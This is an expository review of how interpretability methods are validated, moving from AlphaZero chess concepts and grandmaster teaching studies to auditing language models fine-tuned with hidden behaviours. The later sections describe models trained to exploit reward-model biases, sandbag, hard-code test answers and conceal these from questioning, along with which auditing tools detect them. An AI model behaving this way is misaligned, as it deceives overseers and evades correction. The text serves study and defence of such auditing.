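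minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … subject to *v*·*z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

Here *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the network's activations after *t* moves of the chosen line and of the inferior line. Minimising the sum pushes most entries of *v* to zero, as the penalty in an SAE does. In practice the inequality needs a margin, because a vector of zeros satisfies it as written. For plans that work by preventing something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also added inferior lines that branch off after one move, two moves and so on, which leaves fewer directions that fit by accident.

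Because the constraints cover a sequence of positions, the direction can represent a plan, whereas McGrath and colleagues' probes read one position at a time. The method misses any concept that the network does not store as a direction. It also looks for a single concept behind each plan, although a plan may have several.

To decide which layers to search, Schut and colleagues took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and counted how many independent directions the activations span for each set. The count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games in layer 19, and 6,771 and 6,544 in layer 23. They take this as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack. The sign is weak, because activations that are 3% to 5% more varied need not reflect useful ideas. More varied boards don't explain the difference, though, because the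 same count on the raw input was slightly lower for AlphaZero's games.

### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Some of the many directions the search produces fit only one position or repeat a known idea. Schut and colleagues first tested whether another AI system could learn each concept. They collected example positions in which the concept's inequalities hold, then took an earlier version of AlphaZero from training that chose the final network's preferred move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this student to match the final network's move probabilities on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. They discarded 97.6% of the concepts at this stage.

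For comparison, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games and improved much less. In the cases the paper shows, 50 passes through a concept's examples brought a student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play.

The novelty filter tests whether a concept is easier to describe with directions from AlphaZero's games than with directions from human games. The researchers computed a set of basis directions from each collection of games and approximated the concept as a weighted sum of the first *k* directions in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's basis gave the smaller error for every *k* they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 original concepts, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

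The novelty score measures something narrower than novelty in general. Both sets of directions come from AlphaZero's activations, so the score compares two collections of games as AlphaZero represents them. The concepts also came from AlphaZero's games, which probably favored AlphaZero's basis in the comparison. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a complex idea will usually be related to known ones and that judging its novelty is partly subjective, which is why they wanted a numerical measure.

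### Teaching four grandmasters

The four participants were among the top 0.004% of ranked players, with ratings above 2600. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculated continuations. Finally, they solved new puzzles from the same concepts. The researchers never named a concept or told the players which puzzles belonged together. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

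| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed White's bishop to e3, which follows normal principles. AlphaZero first plays it to g5 so that Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, which weakens the black king, and then retreats it to e3. In one continuation, White then gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stands better, but would be lost without the black pawn on h6. The grandmaster later called the bishop move "clever". On puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

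Schut and colleagues consider this concept new because of how AlphaZero combines two old ideas, provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen. They concede that it is not immediately clear what the concept's puzzles have in common. To describe the new concepts better, they linked them to human-labelled ones by testing which concepts predict each other across positions. This concept had links to space (how much of the board a player controls) and to recapturing pieces. But Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), reports that the whole graph contains 29% of all possible links, so one can learn little about a concept's meaning from a single link, and for most purposes the examples serve as the explanation.

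### How much the scores support

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Schut and colleagues also report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept (standard error 0.12), which they call statistically significant.

That standard error looks too small. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. No set of whole-number changes that fits these counts gives a standard error below about 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors from zero, not seven. A cruder check ignores the size of the changes. If teaching had no effect and each of the ten concepts that changed was equally likely to improve or get worse, eight or more would improve about 5.5% of the time. The result is suggestive, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

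The more serious problem is that the study had no control condition. Schut notes in her thesis that it did not measure improvement on a concept the players had not been taught. They may just have learned to look for the kind of surprising move that engines rate highly. Schut doubts that this effect was large, because top players already work with engines all the time, and she adds that such learning would still be useful.

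The selected puzzles may be good chess lessons whatever concept they illustrate. That would be useful to the players, but it would not support the claim that the extracted directions are distinct concepts. The experiment with AI students gives some reason to suspect this, because students trained on one concept's examples also improved on random positions, and by more than students trained on random positions. A better design would teach two players different concepts and test both players on both concepts.

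Other features of the study could have hidden real learning. Schut reports that after the teaching, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one, which counted as a failure. The players also had only four examples per concept and limited time.

Even a large, controlled study of this kind would not show whether AlphaZero uses the directions when it chooses a move. An earlier version of the work, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that amplifying the directions for human-labelled concepts improved AlphaZero's moves in puzzles. This is evidence that the extraction method can find directions that affect AlphaZero's moves, but the test used concepts that people already had.

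### Scoring an explanation on new positions

Grandmasters are scarce, so tests that rely on them will never cover many moves. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) propose an automatic test. They ask a language model why one chess move is better than another and require the answer to be a motif, a short program that returns true or false for any position. A good motif should return true after the better move and false after the worse one, including in positions the model has not seen.

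They took 100 positions from master games in which the best move keeps a modest advantage and an alternative loses it. From each position, Stockfish plays out several plausible continuations, which yield three groups of boards:

- **Positives** follow the better move and keep the advantage.
- **Negatives** follow the worse move.
- **Nearby negatives** follow the better move, but the player later makes a mistake that loses the advantage.

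The model sees four positives and four negatives and proposes a motif. The researchers then test the motif on eight unseen boards from each of three groups (positives, negatives and nearby negatives), and the score is the lowest of the three accuracies. A motif that is right on seven positives, six negatives and four nearby negatives scores 4/8, or 0.5. The nearby negatives expose motifs that describe an incidental feature of the position. In one case, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the positives from the negatives, but it was also true of the nearby negatives, where the advantage had gone.

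Language models did badly when asked directly. For example, a motif from Anthropic's Opus 5 required only that each side have a queen and at least one rook. It fitted the examples but scored zero.

Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, first has the model build a general set of motifs. The model proposes one motif at a time, and a program measures how often it is true in 100,000 winning positions and 100,000 losing ones. For example, being ahead in material is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. BinProp keeps motifs with a gap of more than one percentage point, but rejects most that largely repeat an existing motif. After 100 proposals, it explains a move by choosing the motifs that have a large gap and fit the example boards.

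| Model | Asked directly | With BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.031 | 0.296 |
| Opus 5 | 0.049 | 0.291 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.085 | 0.254 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.051 | 0.233 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.079 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.173 | 0.214 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.062 | 0.205 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.102 | 0.174 |

BinProp helped every model, but the scores remain low. If a program answered true or false at random, each of its three accuracies would average 0.5, and the lowest of the three would average about 0.35, which is higher than any model scored. Random answers explain nothing, but they score well here because they are rarely wrong on a whole group, while a real motif often holds on all the boards that develop from one position and so scores zero on one group. The comparison still means that the typical BinProp motif fails on at least one kind of new position, and that the gains over direct prompting are more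 informative than the scores themselves.

Press and Golubev give two kinds of evidence that a higher score means a better explanation. They fitted a simple evaluator to sets of ten motifs, and the evaluators for higher-scoring sets matched Stockfish more often on which of two continuations was better (a correlation of 0.66). They also showed pairs of explanations to 15 titled players without saying which method had produced them. The players preferred the higher-scoring one in 60.8% of 232 choices, with a 95% confidence interval from 49.8% to 71.5%. Two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63% of the time, so human preference is a noisy standard.

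The same procedure raised the scores of all eight models in Go, where direct prompting had already done better and the best average was 0.314. The Go motifs concern matters such as territory and groups with few liberties.

BinProp does not examine a chess engine's internals, so it is not an interpretability method, and Press and Golubev say that their score does not measure whether a motif matches the engine's reasoning. They also scored one method that does use a network's internals, Concept-Guided Chess Commentary, which uses probes on Leela Chess Zero to pick relevant concepts and has a language model write about them. With Fable 5 as the writer, it scored 0.051, only slightly above the 0.031 for direct prompting. The comparison is harsh because the commentary could lose content when translated into programs for scoring. Still, the result suggests that adding probe results for known concepts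 to a prompt is not enough to produce explanations that generalise.

The score also doesn't measure novelty. Most of the models' motif sets include material advantage and having both bishops, which any club player knows. A few motifs are stranger. GLM-5.2 counts material only in a block of squares in the middle of the board, and Opus 5 compares how many of each side's legal moves risk losing the piece that moves. An experiment like Schut and colleagues' could test whether a strong player would learn anything from these.

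### Removing memorised openings

New positions are a weaker test if they resemble the old ones. Ordinary chess games all start from the same position, and strong players follow well-known openings, so a network or a probe may recognise familiar arrangements of pieces instead of a strategic idea. Chess960 keeps the way pieces move but shuffles the pieces on the back row, which makes memorised openings useless.

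In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) used Chess960 to test probes for six human concepts. They studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays standard chess at a rating of about 2750 without search but falls to nearly amateur level in Chess960. They trained the probes on standard positions labelled by theme, then tested them on 240 Chess960 positions, 40 per concept, labelled by players rated above 2200. The table gives the accuracy of two of their three kinds of probe, a sparse concept vector like Schut and colleagues' and a logistic regression.

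| Concept | Vector, standard chess | Vector, Chess960 | Regression, standard chess | Regression, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queenside pawn advances | 83.3% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| Kingside pawn advances | 84.6% | 75.8% | 77.2% | 70.4% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 72.9% | 63.3% |
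| Central pawn play | 85.7% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 72.6% |

Accuracy fell for every concept and every kind of probe. Lomasov and colleagues put the fall at 10–20% and conclude that the network relies more on memorised patterns than on an understanding of the concepts. Their own results show a smaller fall, averaging 7.6 percentage points across all 18 comparisons and ranging from 1.5 to 11.7. Only four of the falls exceed ten points.

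The conclusion about the network is also stronger than the test supports. A probe trained on standard positions may have learned a shortcut that fails in Chess960, even if the network still represents the concept there. New probes trained on Chess960 positions might have settled this, but they often did worse than the transferred ones. Lomasov and colleagues suggest that Chess960 positions are harder for the network to parse. Forty positions per concept is also very little data for activations of 1,024 numbers.

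They also found that the concepts became harder to read in deeper layers. Accuracy fell from 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18, which they describe as a drift towards "alien" representations. But accuracy for some familiar concepts, such as material balance, also fell in AlphaZero's later blocks. A fall in accuracy could mean that the later layers contain unfamiliar concepts, but it is not evidence of any particular one.

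A concept extracted from ordinary games should work in Chess960 before anyone calls it a general idea about chess. Researchers could also apply this test to concepts that have no human name. They would take the direction found in standard games, select the Chess960 positions where it is most active and check whether it still predicts which line the engine's search prefers.

### Laboratory checks

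Researchers usually judge a new chess idea using another engine or the network itself, but in biology they can run experiments that don't depend on a model. If a feature in a protein model, or in a genome model trained on DNA, suggests that a protein binds a certain molecule, a laboratory can test whether it does.

Most checks of this kind begin with a database of known annotations, such as which part of a protein binds what. If a feature is active exactly where the database records a binding site, its meaning is clear, but people already had the concept, as they did with king safety in AlphaZero. Mismatches are more interesting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature is active in 50 proteins and the database lists the binding site in 40 of them. Each of the other ten is either a false positive or a gap in the database. If experiments find the site in eight of the ten, the feature's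 precision is 96% instead of 80%, and biologists have learned of eight new binding sites.

Two comparisons would be needed to tell whether such a result supports the method. Individual neurons might match the annotations just as well, in which case the SAE added nothing. An ordinary search for similar sequences might also have picked out the same eight proteins without the network.

A feature that matches no annotation could represent something biologists have not described, or it could be noise. A laboratory can't test it until someone proposes what it means, and Casper considered forming such hypotheses the hard part of interpretability. As with protein structures, an experiment can confirm a prediction without revealing the network's mechanism.

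### Choosing between the substitutes

The three checks fail in different ways, so the choice depends on which mistake a researcher most wants to avoid. An idea fails the teaching test if it is too complex for a grandmaster to learn from four examples, even if AlphaZero relies on it in every game. Schut and colleagues expected this, so they recruited the strongest players they could find, which limited them to four participants. The teaching test therefore favours ideas just beyond what people know.

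Testing on new cases has no such ceiling and takes little work, because a program can score thousands of boards. But the test is only as reliable as the labels on those boards. Stockfish evaluates chess positions well, though most other domains have nothing comparable. The test also works better for findings that someone can write down as a rule, so it would have missed the queen-sacrifice concept, for which the researchers had examples but no definition.

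A laboratory result is the most independent of the three and the slowest to get. It also needs the most human interpretation beforehand, because a researcher has to turn a feature into a specific claim about a molecule.

None of these checks shows that the network uses what the method found. An intervention can, even if no one understands the concept. A researcher could use the inequalities to predict which positions should be affected by suppressing one of the new AlphaZero directions, then suppress it and count how often the network changes its preferred line in those positions and in unrelated ones. Combined with a control concept for the human players, this would test separately whether the examples teach people something and whether the direction is part of how AlphaZero plays. The grandmaster study does not separate these two claims.

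## Tests on language models with a planted behaviour

Researchers can use the rules of Othello to compute what a model's activations should contain, but they have no such rules for language models. Instead, they fine-tune an existing model (train it further on new examples) until it has a secret, a quirk or a false belief. They then check whether an interpretability method, or a team that does not know what they planted, can find it. Researchers call a model trained for this purpose a model organism, by analogy with laboratory animals.

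The researchers know what they trained the model to do, but not how the model does it, so their ground truth is weaker than for a compiled network. It is still easy to use, because a judge can compare a one-sentence finding, such as "the model favours Russia in policy discussions", with the training goal.

Unlike tests on games, these tests also need to compare white-box methods, which use the model's internals, with black-box methods, which use only its inputs and outputs. A chatbot can answer questions about itself, so reading its activations gains little if the chatbot reveals the secret when asked. Most researchers therefore make this comparison and also train the model to keep the secret.

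### Planted triggers in image classifiers

An early benchmark of this kind, in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023), used an image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The researchers fine-tuned it so that each of 12 triggers made it give a wrong answer. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into the photograph, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin. Four were ordinary objects already in the scene, such as a fork, which made it answer "cicada". The pasted pictures worked 92–98% of the time, the styles 82–100% and the ordinary objects 31–43%.

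Like an unknown bug, a trigger goes unnoticed in ordinary testing unless a test image happens to contain it. Casper and colleagues first tested 16 saliency tools, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the network's answer. They gave the tools a large advantage by supplying images with the trigger already pasted in. Most still struggled to beat a simple edge detector at locating the trigger.

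Casper and colleagues also tested seven tools that generate images from scratch to provoke a chosen answer, and measured how much the images helped people identify the trigger. These tools did better with less information but left much room for improvement. They call the benchmark one way to gain evidence about a tool, not a sufficient measure of its value.

### The auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set human teams a game of finding an objective planted in a language model. They trained the model to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

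Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Organism Lottery* that the teams identified the objective partly by inspecting which SAE features were active. But SAEs were only one of several techniques. Marks and colleagues also had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and had it continue plain text outside the chat format. Both techniques may get around training that taught the model to hide something when it replies as the assistant. The success of three of the four teams therefore does not show how much the SAEs contributed.

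A game with human teams is also hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer cannot play again. Bricken and colleagues replaced the teams with AI agents, which can start afresh on the same model any number of times. Taylor and colleagues ran another game in which the models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests, and black-box access was not enough to identify them.

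### Activation oracles and the Jacobian lens

Unlike an SAE, whose features someone still has to interpret, an activation oracle answers questions about activations in ordinary language. It is a language model that researchers have fine-tuned to accept another model's activations as input. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs from copies of the models they wanted to study. To question a model, they proceed as follows:

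1. They run the model on a text and store its activations at one layer.
2. They write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, a placeholder for each stored activation and a question, such as "Is this statement true?"
3. After the oracle's second layer, they add each stored activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at the matching placeholder.
4. The oracle answers in words.

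They scale *v* to the length of *h* before adding it, so the new activation is

*h*′ = *h* + |*h*| × *v* ÷ |*v*|

This lets the oracle accept activations of very different sizes. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a chatbot had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after the stored activations. The training data included no activations from a fine-tuned model.

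They then tested the oracle on models with secrets. Twenty models had each learned to help users guess a word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On another model, which secretly followed encoded instructions, the corresponding scores were 59% and 52%. A third task was to identify the gender a model assumed its user to be. The best black-box method had the model finish a user's message that began with words like "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat that method on two of the three tasks.

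An oracle could do well without reading anything the model has worked out. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that it may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, in which case a person who read the text would do as well. This is less of a problem for the secret words, which never appear in the text. Karvonen and colleagues also wrote the oracle's questions knowing what kind of secret each model had, whereas an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know what to ask.

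The Jacobian lens is a refinement of the logit lens, which assumes that every layer represents information in the same way and therefore often gives nonsense in earlier layers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrected for this with a matrix for each layer *ℓ*:

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) ÷ ∂*h*(*ℓ*, *t*)

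The derivative measures how much a small change to the activation at token *t* in layer *ℓ* changes the final layer's activation at the same token or a later one, *t*′. The average is taken over many tokens in 1,000 texts, so it captures what an activation tends to make the model say in general, not its effect in one particular sentence. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by *J*ₗ and then apply the output layer, which gives a ranked list of words. The logit lens is the special case in which *J*ₗ leaves the activation unchanged.

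When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens listed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In a model trained to please biased reward models, it listed "reward" and "bias", and in one trained to write malicious code, it listed "secretly" and "trick". These examples are suggestive, but the researchers already knew what each model had learned, which makes it easy to notice a fitting word in a long list. The lens also covers only concepts that fit into a single token, and its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the network.

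### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues wanted to compare tools on many planted behaviours instead of one. They fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional AI system, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another becomes increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects.

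The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 synthetic documents describing fictional evaluations in which the AI system had shown it. The models often confessed to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers used two methods to train them not to. The weaker method trained the model on corrected answers, and the stronger one also penalised the original confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of planting them and the two ways of hiding them gave 56 models.

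The investigator was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and use one additional tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
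| Continuing plain text, helper model writes the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, helper model writes the prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, helper model writes the openings | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The top black-box tools helped only when a helper model generated many varied prompts for them. When the agent had to write its own prompts, it didn't use the plain-text tool at all in two thirds of the runs.

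The five white-box tools helped on one type of model. When the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When the behaviour had been planted through conversations, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. After the stronger training against confession, the average rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with the tools than with chat alone. Activation oracles and one kind of steering were the most useful of the five, while SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

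SAEs made a clear difference on one model, which is sceptical about AI regulation when it discusses specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in only one of 16 runs. It succeeded in eight runs with SAEs, which listed features related to AI governance and criticism of governments, in 14 with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. This model was one of 12 that the researchers had used to refine their tools, so its results may overstate how well the tools work. All 12 had the weaker training against confession, which may explain some of the drop on the other models.

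Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an agent could fail to use the right evidence even when a tool produced it. One model writes fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The SAE listed a feature for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded by asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The researchers conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence fits a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right hypothesis, as Casper argued in 2023. They expect stronger agents to narrow the gap.

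The success rates need careful interpretation. A run counts as a success if one guess in ten is right, and behaviours such as flattery are visible in ordinary replies. The researchers also gave the agent no tool for comparing the model with the original Llama, which can make a planted behaviour much easier to find.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms built from seven models. They ran each organism and the model it came from on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activations from the organism's and averaged the differences over all samples. If fine-tuning had affected only the planted behaviour, these averages should contain no information about it.

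Minder and colleagues converted the averages into words with a method similar to the logit lens, and 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning. They also added the averages to a fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. With the averages added, a model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

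An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to describe what each organism had learned, and another model graded its answers from 1 to 5.

| What the agent received | Organisms graded 2 or higher | Organisms graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, and 5 prompts to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts to the models | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 usually requires only the general topic, such as baking, so 91% overstates how much the agent discovered. But the activation differences alone were more useful than 50 prompts, which suggests that these organisms are unusually easy for white-box methods.

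Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If all the training documents concern cake, the model can improve its predictions by representing cake all the time, even when it reads about something else. To test this, they replaced the part of each activation that lay along the average difference with the original model's value. The models then predicted the fine-tuning documents less well. Two of the three models also predicted ordinary text better, as expected if the constant signal did harm there. The third showed no clear change beyond the general disruption.

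Ordinary training uses varied data, which would not reward a constant signal of this kind. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after the broad fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. They then diluted the narrow data with unrelated documents. Adding one for every ten documents about the planted facts weakened the traces considerably, and at equal amounts the agent no longer averaged a grade above 2. But the models also learned the planted facts less well, one of them much less well.

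This casts doubt on successes with model organisms and makes the failures more striking. The AuditBench models were also narrowly fine-tuned and so probably contained similar traces, yet most of the white-box tools did badly.

### How the model was trained

In July 2026, Szablewski and colleagues tested whether the training method affects how easily researchers can interpret a model. Sheshadri and colleagues had varied the training without controlling for how often each model showed its quirk. Some models may show their quirk more often than others, which would make it easier to find.

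Szablewski and colleagues used three harmless quirks: eight false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in conversations about the military. They planted these in two small models of about a billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, using seven training methods:

- training on example conversations, on synthetic documents, or on pairs of answers in which the model learns to prefer the one that shows the quirk
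- each of these three again, with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in
- the integrated method, which repeats a stage of OLMo's original training with the quirk worked into the original data

The integrated method is meant to resemble how a quirk might arise by accident. It is possible because OLMo's developers published their training data.

The researchers adjusted the amount of training until the model versions with the same quirk showed it about equally often when the topic came up, in most cases within six percentage points of the integrated version. They also checked that the models rarely showed the quirk on other topics, and that an AI investigator could not guess it from ordinary output. They excluded the submarine models trained on documents because the investigator could often guess the quirk.

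This gave 61 models, including copies trained on the same data in a different order. The researchers then made 96 more by distillation, which trains a fresh model (the student) on answers written by one of the others (its teacher). Each student had a different architecture from its teacher. The table shows how often an investigator who did not know the quirk could identify it with the help of an activation oracle.

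| Models | Average success with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Organisms trained directly | 41.1% |
| Those trained with the integrated method | 10.8% |
| All distilled students | 16.3% |
| Students of models trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of models trained on pairs of answers | 5.6% |

An oracle would therefore look fairly good or nearly useless depending on how the researchers built the test, even when the quirk was about equally strong. Szablewski and colleagues also tested the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and steering with activation differences, and scores varied widely for all of them. No ranking of the training methods held across quirks, tools and models, except that the integrated method usually produced some of the hardest models to read. They left SAEs out of the main comparison because they found so little valid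 signal from them.

They suggest that the students are hard to interpret because their training data contains only the teacher's ordinary answers, in which the quirk appears now and then, and none of the unnatural documents or conversations used to train the teacher. Distillation also takes much less compute than repeating part of a model's original training.

Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it lowered the score substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and made little difference in four. This disagrees with Minder and colleagues, who found that adding unrelated text reduced readability. Their models also learned the planted facts less well, so some of that drop may have come from a weaker behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues compensated for the weakening with more training, which may partly explain the disagreement.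 This explanation is not certain, because the two studies also used different models and tools.

Submarine models trained on newly generated synthetic data were consistently harder to read than those trained on data from existing sources, although both groups showed the quirk equally often. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, but the researchers checked this only for the cake quirk, which was hard to read in every version. The tools also worked better when they could compare the organism with its original model, but a real commercial model often has no suitable version to compare with.

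The planted quirks were weak in some cases. The OLMo models preferred Italian food in only about 9% to 15% of answers about food, compared with 3% before training, so missing this preference is not a serious failure for a method. The study gives stronger evidence about how to design these tests than about how well any of the tools work.

### Pando and the sample-only baseline

An interpretability tool can seem to work because it gets a model to reveal something that a good question would also have revealed. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder and presents a benchmark designed to control for it.

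Pando fine-tunes a Gemma 2 model with two billion parameters to make yes-or-no decisions according to a hidden rule. Each input has ten labelled fields. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car, given its year, colour, horsepower and so on. The rule is a randomly generated decision tree that uses one to four of the fields, and every path through the tree tests the same fields. For example, a tree that uses colour and year might accept red cars made after 2010 and have a different cut-off year for each of the other colours.

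Zhong and colleagues trained 720 models and kept only those that followed their rule at least 95% of the time. A third of the models learned to give their true reason after each decision, a third learned to give a false reason that named only irrelevant fields, and the rest were not trained to explain their decisions.

GPT-5.1 then received ten inputs with the model's decisions and, in most conditions, one other kind of information about the same inputs. It proposed a rule, which GPT-4.1 applied to 90 new inputs. The score is the share of the model's decisions that GPT-4.1 predicted correctly. About half the answers are yes and half are no, so guessing would score about 50%.

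| Information added to the ten examples | No explanation training | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing with transcoders | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
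| None, but a program searches all matching trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about two points. When the model gave its true reasons, asking it worked best. Otherwise, the only white-box methods that helped were gradients, which estimate how much each field affects the decision, and relevance patching, a refinement of the same idea. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing did about as well as using no method.

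The last row makes the gains look smaller. It comes from a program that takes a majority vote among decision trees that fit the ten examples. The program has no access to the model's internals, but it is built to assume, correctly, that the rule is a tree, which gives it an advantage. It came within about three points of relevance patching in every condition, and within 0.2 points for models with false reasons. Some of the internal methods' gains could therefore have come from better reasoning about the same ten examples.

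Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let *D* be the examples, *V* the model's explanation, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's decision on it. The best possible accuracy with a tool's output *W* exceeds the best possible accuracy without it by at most

√(½ × *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

Here *I* measures how much information *W* adds about the decision beyond the other three. If a true explanation already determines the decision, *I* is zero and no tool can help. A test on a model that explains itself honestly therefore cannot show that looking inside is useful.

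To see why most tools failed, the researchers scored how strongly each tool's output pointed to each field, then analysed what explained the variation in scores. Whether a field was part of the rule explained an additional 56% of the variation for relevance patching and 19% for gradients, but at most about 2% for the SAE and logit-lens scores. The logit-lens scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, whether or not the rule used it. This resembles the difference in other networks between representing information and using it, since the model represents the colour of every car even when colour has no effect on the decision.

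An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours trying to improve on these methods. It ran 78 experiments and gained only one or two points over relevance patching.

Pando is a narrow test, with artificial rules, explicitly labelled fields and a small model. The agent sees only random examples, although choosing its own would help with the deeper trees, where every method scored just 57–61%. The training was also narrow, and the results of Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a different recipe would give different scores. Zhong and colleagues reply that methods which fail in such a favourable setting are unlikely to succeed in a harder one.

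That holds for predicting decisions, but auditors often have a different task. Pando gives its agent the decision to study and the ten fields that might matter. An auditor of an unfamiliar model first needs to know where to look, and an SAE that points to "AI regulation" can be useful for this even if it doesn't help work out an exact rule.

### What a demanding test needs

When researchers compare tests, the models should show their planted quirks equally strongly, because a strong quirk is easier to find than a weak one. Otherwise, a difference in results may not reflect a difference between the tools. They should also report how often the model showed the behaviour before training. OLMo brought up submarines in 20.7% of the military conversations even before training, so a later rate of 80% is a smaller change than it seems.

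Realistic training is the hardest condition to meet because nobody knows how a dangerous behaviour would arise in a frontier model. Using several training methods is a reasonable substitute. If a tool finds a behaviour in models trained on documents, in distilled students and in models with integrated training, it is less likely to depend on a quirk of one method.

Black-box baselines need as much care as the tools they are compared with. In AuditBench, the same three black-box techniques rose from about 35% to over 50% when a helper model wrote the prompts. A researcher who compared a white-box tool only with the plain versions might have reported a gain that disappears against the improved ones.

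In blinded judging, whoever proposes a hypothesis from the tool's output must not know the planted behaviour, and a separate judge who does know it grades the hypothesis. Szablewski and colleagues did this for activation oracles and steering. For the two lenses, they instead scored how many of the listed words were relevant, which does not show that anyone could have recognised the planted behaviour from the list.

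| Test | Expression matched | Realistic training | Black-box baseline | Blinded judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
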